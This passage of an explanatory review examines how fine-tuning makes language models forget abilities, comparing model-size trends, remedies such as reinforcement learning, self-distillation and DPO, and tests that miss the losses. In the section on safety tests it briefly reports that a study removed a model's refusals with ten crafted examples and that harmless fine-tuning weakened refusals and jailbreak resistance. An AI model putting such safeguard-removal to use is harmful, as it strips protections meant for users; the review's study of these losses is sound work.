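The next table compares Ramasesh and colleagues' main image experiment with the two studies in which larger language models forgot more.

| | Ramasesh and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Riemer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model could forget | An earlier fine-tuned task | General capabilities | General capabilities |
| How they scored it | Best accuracy on both tasks over many settings | Average relative drop over five rounds | Absolute and relative drop after one round |
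| Ceiling or chance | Mostly 95% to 99% before Task B | Knowledge scores end near chance | Average of 48% to 68% before training |
| Training settings | Four to six learning rates per model | One learning rate for all | One learning rate, chosen on the 3B model |
| New data | 25,000 images per task, ten passes | Three passes through each task's data | 1,000 examples per task, one pass |
| New task against old | Object photographs in both | Short writing against multiple-choice tests | Short writing against six mixed benchmarks |

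Each of these differences could affect the size trend, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

#### Scoring and settings

The best-tested difference between the image-classifier and language-model studies is the choice of training settings. A shared learning rate that is too high for large models would exaggerate their forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues avoid this in their frontier by taking the best result over several learning rates.

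*RL's Razor* and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* also tried many settings, and in both papers the larger Qwen 2.5 models were at no disadvantage. But any advantage they had was much smaller than that of the larger image models.

The reverse test is to compare image models at one shared setting. Hwang and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate for every model in their size comparisons and found no benefit from size. They measured robustness to unusual images instead of performance on an earlier task, so the settings may not be the only reason.

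#### Ceilings and floors

Accuracy measures only whether the right class scores highest. A classifier that is right by a wide margin can change a good deal before any of its answers flip, and large image models that score 99% on Task A may have wide margins. This ceiling effect would make larger models seem to forget less, but it probably isn't the full explanation, because the ResNets whose Task A performance Ramasesh and colleagues limited showed the same trend at lower accuracy. Nobody in these studies checked the margins directly.

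Floor effects work in the opposite direction, as they did for BLOOMZ and for the ResNets trained on house numbers, but they can't explain Riemer and colleagues' results.

#### An earlier task or general capabilities

In the image results, the larger models kept a greater share of both their earlier fine-tuned tasks and their general capabilities. The losses were bigger when measured on the pretraining task, but the trend did not reverse. This counts against the idea that larger models forget less of their earlier fine-tuned tasks but more of their general capabilities.

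For language models, the explanation remains open. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B lost fewer points on its earlier tuned tasks than on general tests, but they didn't compare several sizes of one model family. None of the size comparisons described so far measured both kinds of forgetting at each size.

#### Similarity of the tasks

Training on a new task has to change a model less when the task resembles what the model has already learned. Ramasesh and colleagues estimated this resemblance by freezing a pretrained network and training only a new output layer. With this method, a 101-layer ResNet reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 97% when they trained the whole network. On images of house numbers it reached only 38%, against 90%. The pretrained features already suited CIFAR-10 but had to change a lot for house numbers, which fits the finding that training on house numbers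 reduced accuracy on the pretraining task far more.

Graldi and colleagues tested how task similarity interacts with network size. They divided a set of small ImageNet pictures into tasks with different numbers of classes, reasoning that tasks with many varied classes have more in common. With 40 classes per task, the features a network learned on the first task also worked for later tasks, so they stopped changing much. The researchers call this the pretraining effect. Whenever it occurred, wider networks forgot less, as Ramasesh and colleagues had found with real pretraining.

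This explanation reconciles the image studies most completely. If it is right, size should help when new tasks can reuse old features and stop helping when they can't. The evidence that it also applies to language models is circumstantial and comes mainly from comparing two sets of models. The s1.1 models, which trained on worked solutions, forgot less at larger sizes, while Riemer and colleagues' models, which trained on short writing tasks, forgot more.

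Task dissimilarity alone can't explain why larger language models forget more. House numbers were the least familiar task for the Vision Transformers, yet after training on them the largest model kept 63% of its pretraining accuracy and the smallest kept 3%.

#### Amount of new data

Riemer and colleagues say that their result directly contradicts Ramasesh and colleagues', and that dataset size may be the reason.

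Hwang and colleagues' image experiments offer some support. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet-1K, it lost more accuracy on both ordinary and unusual images, and changing the learning rate or the number of passes didn't prevent this. They call the amount of fine-tuning data a major determinant of this collapse. However, they tested the effect of data on models that differed in pretraining, not in size.

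Evidence from language models points the other way. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that in Pythia, an open family of language models, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.10 nats at 12 billion. (A one-nat rise in loss means that the probability the model gives the correct token is divided by about 2.7, on average.) The paper attributes this to the large models seeing much less new text per parameter, and it found that forgetting at scale is "deferred rather than absent" when training continues on more text. The 410-million-parameter model, trained on 400 million tokens of code, forgot 1.27 nats.

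Like the spare-capacity argument, this predicts the opposite of what Riemer and colleagues found. Too little new data may well cause a different kind of damage. For instance, the model might learn a habit from a narrow sample and then apply it everywhere. But none of these studies varied the amount of instruction data across several model sizes.

#### The output layer

The last difference, which has received less attention, is in the output layer. In Ramasesh and colleagues' main test, each task had its own output layer, and training on one task did not change the other's. A language model has a single output layer, so learning to write headlines can also change the scores it gives to tokens used in exam answers or code.

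Ramasesh and colleagues did try a single output layer, with five broad categories from CIFAR-100. The aquatic mammals, for example, were dolphins in Task A and whales in Task B. Larger models again forgot less. But all five categories occurred in both tasks, so every output had training examples in each task.

Unused outputs may contribute a great deal to forgetting in language models. *A Deafening Silence* traces forgetting to the output embeddings (the weights that determine each token's score) of tokens that never appear in the new data. A change to the optimiser that adds no computation reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% across seven models. Hwang and colleagues cite a similar result for images, a 2024 study by Mai and others. When fine-tuning covered only some classes, accuracy on the missing classes fell mostly because their scores were out of line with the rest, while the underlying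 features stayed largely intact.

If the same kind of update shifts these scores further in a larger language model, that model could lose more on general tests, even though a large classifier with separate output layers would not. This is a conjecture, which could be tested by training several sizes of one model family on the same small instruction set, with and without protection for the unused tokens, and checking whether the protection closes the gap between sizes.

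## What does this mean for models that are updated after deployment?

Anyone who trains a released model further should expect it to lose some of its abilities, and choosing a larger model doesn't remove that risk. The new-task score gives little information about the loss, and testing on one or two familiar benchmarks can miss it. Several methods limit the damage, but most require extra computation or reduce the new-task gain, and only one has been tried on models above 14 billion parameters.

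### Who trains a released model further

A deployed language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, note that current systems adapt in use through prompts and retrieved documents, while their weights stay the same. The weights change only when someone runs another round of training, usually in one of these situations:

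- The developer trains a new version. It has the original pretraining and safety data, and it can run its own tests before release.
- A customer uses a fine-tuning service. The customer sends examples to the developer or a cloud company, which trains a private copy. The customer usually sees neither the weights nor the original data, and may control only a few settings.
- A firm downloads an open model and trains it on its own computers. It has the weights but rarely the original data. Thede and colleagues, several of whom work at the legal-information company Thomson Reuters, call this use of other developers' models ubiquitous.

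The available remedies depend on who updates the model. Only the developer can replay the real pretraining data. A firm with an open model can apply a KL penalty because it can compute the original model's output probabilities, but a customer of a fine-tuning service can do so only if the service offers it. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that such penalties can require more storage and computation.

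The experiments in which larger models forgot more all used open models, so they are most relevant to the third situation. Harmon and colleagues' comparison of released models, in which larger models forgot less, is closer to the first situation.

### Which checks miss the damage

The largest example is the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that Thede and colleagues trained on legal data. Its scores on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose slightly, so a firm that ran only those two tests would have approved the update. But its answers became 4.3% less verbose, and its robustness across languages, measured with school maths problems in several languages and a broader multilingual test, fell by 16.4%. These are relative changes, so a model that scored 60% on the multilingual tests before training would have scored about 50% after it.

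A smaller legal update mostly harmed performance in other areas. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach trained the 7B Qwen 2.5 model for two passes on 1,501 bar-exam examples. The table gives the model's scores before and after training, with a column for self-distillation, a method described below. The researchers had already chosen the settings of both methods to balance gain and retention.

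| Test | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (new task) | 49.7 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 71.0 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 47.9 | 39.3 | 45.4 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 73.3 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Coding | 60.1 | 45.4 | 55.1 |
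| MATH (competition problems) | 72.3 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 77.2 | 65.2 | 70.9 |

IFEval would have flagged this update, but it did not detect the damage to the 80B model. The model's MMLU score changed by 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 19 points and its refusal score by 12. Neither the gain on the bar exam nor the MMLU score indicates those losses.

Researchers disagree about how many tests are enough. Thede and colleagues found that most of the abilities they measured changed fairly independently of each other, with a median absolute correlation of 0.21. Even when a model's average score across all tests hardly changed, it had often lost a lot in one area. Joshi, Srebro and Malach, however, found strong correlations between most of their nine tests. On each of their tasks, three tests (knowledge, mathematics and refusals) led them to choose the same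 training settings as all nine.

Both findings can be right. Three tests may be enough to rank different training runs of one model, because a harsh run damages most abilities. But they can't reveal a loss in an ability that none of them covers, and even the full set of nine included no test in other languages. A firm that serves customers in Spanish and German should therefore test the model in both languages, whatever a general suite shows.

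Sometimes an update harms even the task it was meant to improve. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model, which reasons at length before answering, on medical questions whose reference answers contained no reasoning. After training, its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273.

### Reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

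The main experiments in *RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the 3B Qwen 2.5 model, with mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as new tasks. The only reward in reinforcement learning was for a correct final answer. The MIT study trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and the average score on six general benchmarks. As new-task accuracy rose, the average hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with ordinary fine-tuning. It fell most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The same difference appeared in a robot-control model with seven billion parameters.

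The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time, correctly with one phrasing 30% of the time, and correctly with another phrasing 20% of the time. Rewarding both correct phrasings moves the model towards a 60/40 split between them. The KL divergence from its old behaviour is then ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69 nats. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples that all use the second phrasing moves the model towards using it every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61 nats. Both methods make the model answer correctly every time, but fine-tuning changes it more than necessary.

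The paper proves a general version of this for a simplified setting. Among all output distributions q that are always correct, keeping only the model's correct answers gives the one that minimises

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where p is the model's original distribution over answers y.

Distance from the original model on the new task also predicted forgetting. The best predictor was the same kind of divergence with the two distributions swapped, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small digit-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Other checks suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. A model trained only on its own correct answers retained about as much as one trained with full reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model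 caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

This suggests a warning signal that is easy for developers to check, since they can measure the divergence without testing old abilities. At 71%, it can't replace those tests. Joshi, Srebro and Malach found no warning sign in the training loss or the weights, but they don't report trying this divergence.

They also tested how much of the advantage remains against ordinary fine-tuning with gentler settings. The next table shows results for two Llama models trained on general-knowledge questions or on instruction following. Points lost are averaged over five other tests, and a negative number means an improvement.

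| Training | 1B: gain | 1B: points lost | 8B: gain | 8B: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, gentle fine-tuning | 6.2 | 2.7 | 12.1 | −0.6 |
| Knowledge, reinforcement learning | 8.7 | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Instructions, gentle fine-tuning | 24.6 | 3.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 |
| Instructions, reinforcement learning | 21.6 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 2.0 |

Reinforcement learning retained more than gentle fine-tuning in the 1B model, but gentle fine-tuning did slightly better in the 8B model. The losses under reinforcement learning were larger at 8B than at 1B on both tasks. This is weak evidence that size matters, because the two models come from different Llama releases, and on the knowledge task only the 1B run included a KL penalty.

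Reinforcement learning also needs answers that can be scored reliably, so it suits maths problems better than legal advice. It takes much more compute as well. In *RL's Razor*, the model wrote 64 answers for each prompt.

### Self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to get the same benefit from example answers, without a reward. In self-distillation fine-tuning, one copy of the model, the teacher, is given both the question and a worked answer. Another copy, the student, gets only the question and writes its own response. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

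The method relies on a teacher that performs better than the student but still behaves much like the original model. On tool use, the 7B Qwen 2.5 model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when shown the worked answer. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

The table compares three methods on that model. The middle row shows ordinary fine-tuning followed by a repair stage, which trains the model to behave like its original version on general prompts. Points lost are averaged over the six benchmarks used in *RL's Razor*.

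| Method | Chemistry: gain / lost | Tool use: gain / lost | Medicine: gain / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.1 / 12.1 | 20.3 / 9.5 | 5.4 / 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then repair | 33.9 / 5.3 | 20.2 / 1.8 | 5.5 / 2.9 |
| Self-distillation | 38.1 / 1.0 | 27.7 / 0.1 | 10.1 / 0.1 |

Self-distillation also taught the model new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

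Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by new-task score alone, which puts ordinary fine-tuning at a disadvantage. When Joshi, Srebro and Malach also counted retention, they found ordinary fine-tuning competitive on chemistry and tool use at both 7B and 14B, though self-distillation still did better on the bar exam. In the bar-exam table above, self-distillation left IFEval at 50, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. It also weakened resistance to jailbreaks.

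Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of ordinary fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach estimate 1.9 times for training, or 1.3 times when they include testing. The student model can also pick up odd behaviors from the teacher, such as starting with "Based on the text..." when no text is present.

Model size also affects self-distillation, because a small model learns little from seeing a worked answer. On chemistry, self-distillation gave lower new-task accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning at 3B, but its accuracy was four points higher at 7B and seven points higher at 14B. These results don't show whether retention also improves with size.

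### Mixing data, merging models and preference training

Thede and colleagues tested simpler remedies on their three medium-sized models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Replacing the legal mixture with general instruction data slightly increased losses in mathematics and reasoning but reduced losses in response coverage and output format. Removing the general half of that mixture made some abilities decline more and others less. Riemer and colleagues had more success with replay, but they mixed in ordinary web text, which is closer to pretraining data than instructions are.

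They also tried merging, which combines the weights of the original and updated models. Giving more weight to the original preserved more abilities but lost more of the legal improvement. LoRA had a similar trade-off, with low ranks and low learning rates protecting old abilities but reducing the legal improvement. They compared several ways of merging on Llama 3.1 8B, and none avoided the trade-off.

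Preference training with DPO looks more promising. Applying it after instruction tuning repaired much of the damage in the Llama models. The loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and coverage of the expected content went from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it. DPO on its own improved scores on the legal benchmark more than instruction tuning did in five of the seven models, so its smaller losses don't simply mean that the models learned less. However, DPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, and it made some models refuse fewer harmful requests.

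The next table lists what each method requires and where researchers have measured retention.

| Method | Extra cost or requirement | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen for retention | Trial runs (4 to 21 per task), with tests of old abilities | Llama 1B, 8B; Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B |
| Replay and KL penalty (Riemer and colleagues) | Substitute data; four times the computation at a replay rate of 3 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 14B |
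| Reinforcement learning | A reliable score for each answer; many sampled answers | Qwen 2.5 3B; Llama 1B, 8B; three models of 8B to 14B |
| Self-distillation | 1.9 to 2.5 times the training computation | Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | Seven models, 4B to 80B |
| Merging, low-rank LoRA | Smaller new-task gain | Three models of 8B to 14B |

Only DPO has results here at 70 and 80 billion parameters, and the CapTrack size groups mix model families. For the other methods, a team updating a 70B model has to extrapolate from models at most a fifth of that size. Replay protected Riemer and colleagues' small models better than their large ones, so the extrapolation may be too optimistic.

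### Do safety tests need repeating after a small update?

The evidence favours repeating safety tests after every update, however small. In the bar-exam run, training on 1,501 harmless examples lowered the 7B model's refusal score by 12 points. Zheng and colleagues removed a model's refusals entirely with ten examples, though they wrote those examples to make the model obey. None of the studies identifies a number of examples below which an update is safe.

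A short test can miss a moderate loss. If a model scores 77% on 200 harmful prompts, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way. With the 1,425 test prompts that Joshi, Srebro and Malach used, it is about two points. They measured a drop of about two points in refusals after chemistry training, which a 200-prompt test could easily have missed.

Testers should also compare each new version with the original release, as well as the previous version. If every monthly update lost 2% of the remaining score, each loss would look harmless, but after two years the model would have lost 38% of its original score. Real losses may not be this steady, since much of the loss in Luo and colleagues' experiments came early. Comparing with the original shows the total loss either way, and it requires no extra testing if the developer has kept the old results.

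### The European rule on modified models

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider with legal duties of their own if the modification uses enough computation. The indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one classed as posing systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life cycle.

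A fine-tune on 1,000 examples falls far below this line. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For a 14B model and examples of 500 tokens each, that gives

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (1,000 × 500) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ operations

The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 800,000 times as much. Even the 60,000 examples that Thede and colleagues used on Llama 70B would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 1,000 tokens each, less than a thousandth of that threshold.

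The threshold is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model forgets. Riemer and colleagues' 14B model lost 20.9 points after a single pass through 1,000 short examples. A firm could cause a loss that large without becoming a provider under this test, although it may have other duties if it uses the model in a high-risk system, such as one for hiring.

### Larger closed models

The largest model in the controlled experiments has 80 billion parameters but activates only about three billion of them per token. *RL's Razor* acknowledges that the link between divergence and forgetting is untested at the scale of the most capable models. Developers of closed models tend to keep model sizes, data and training methods private, so outsiders can't tell where those models would fall on the trends described here.

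Forgetting probably also affects models that are updated after deployment, because further training does nothing to protect abilities it never exercises, and no result here suggests that size alone changes this. There is some direct evidence for closed models too. Qi and others (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service and found that even harmless instruction data weakened its refusals. The amounts lost, the best settings and the direction of any size trend are much less likely to carry over to these models, because they already differ between open models of the same size.

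Customers of a closed model can still measure the change. Most of the tests in CapTrack need only the model's answers, and the whole suite has about 19,300 items, so a customer could run it, or the parts that matter to them, before and after an update. The results would include the effects of any filters the service adds to the model, which the customer's users will also encounter.
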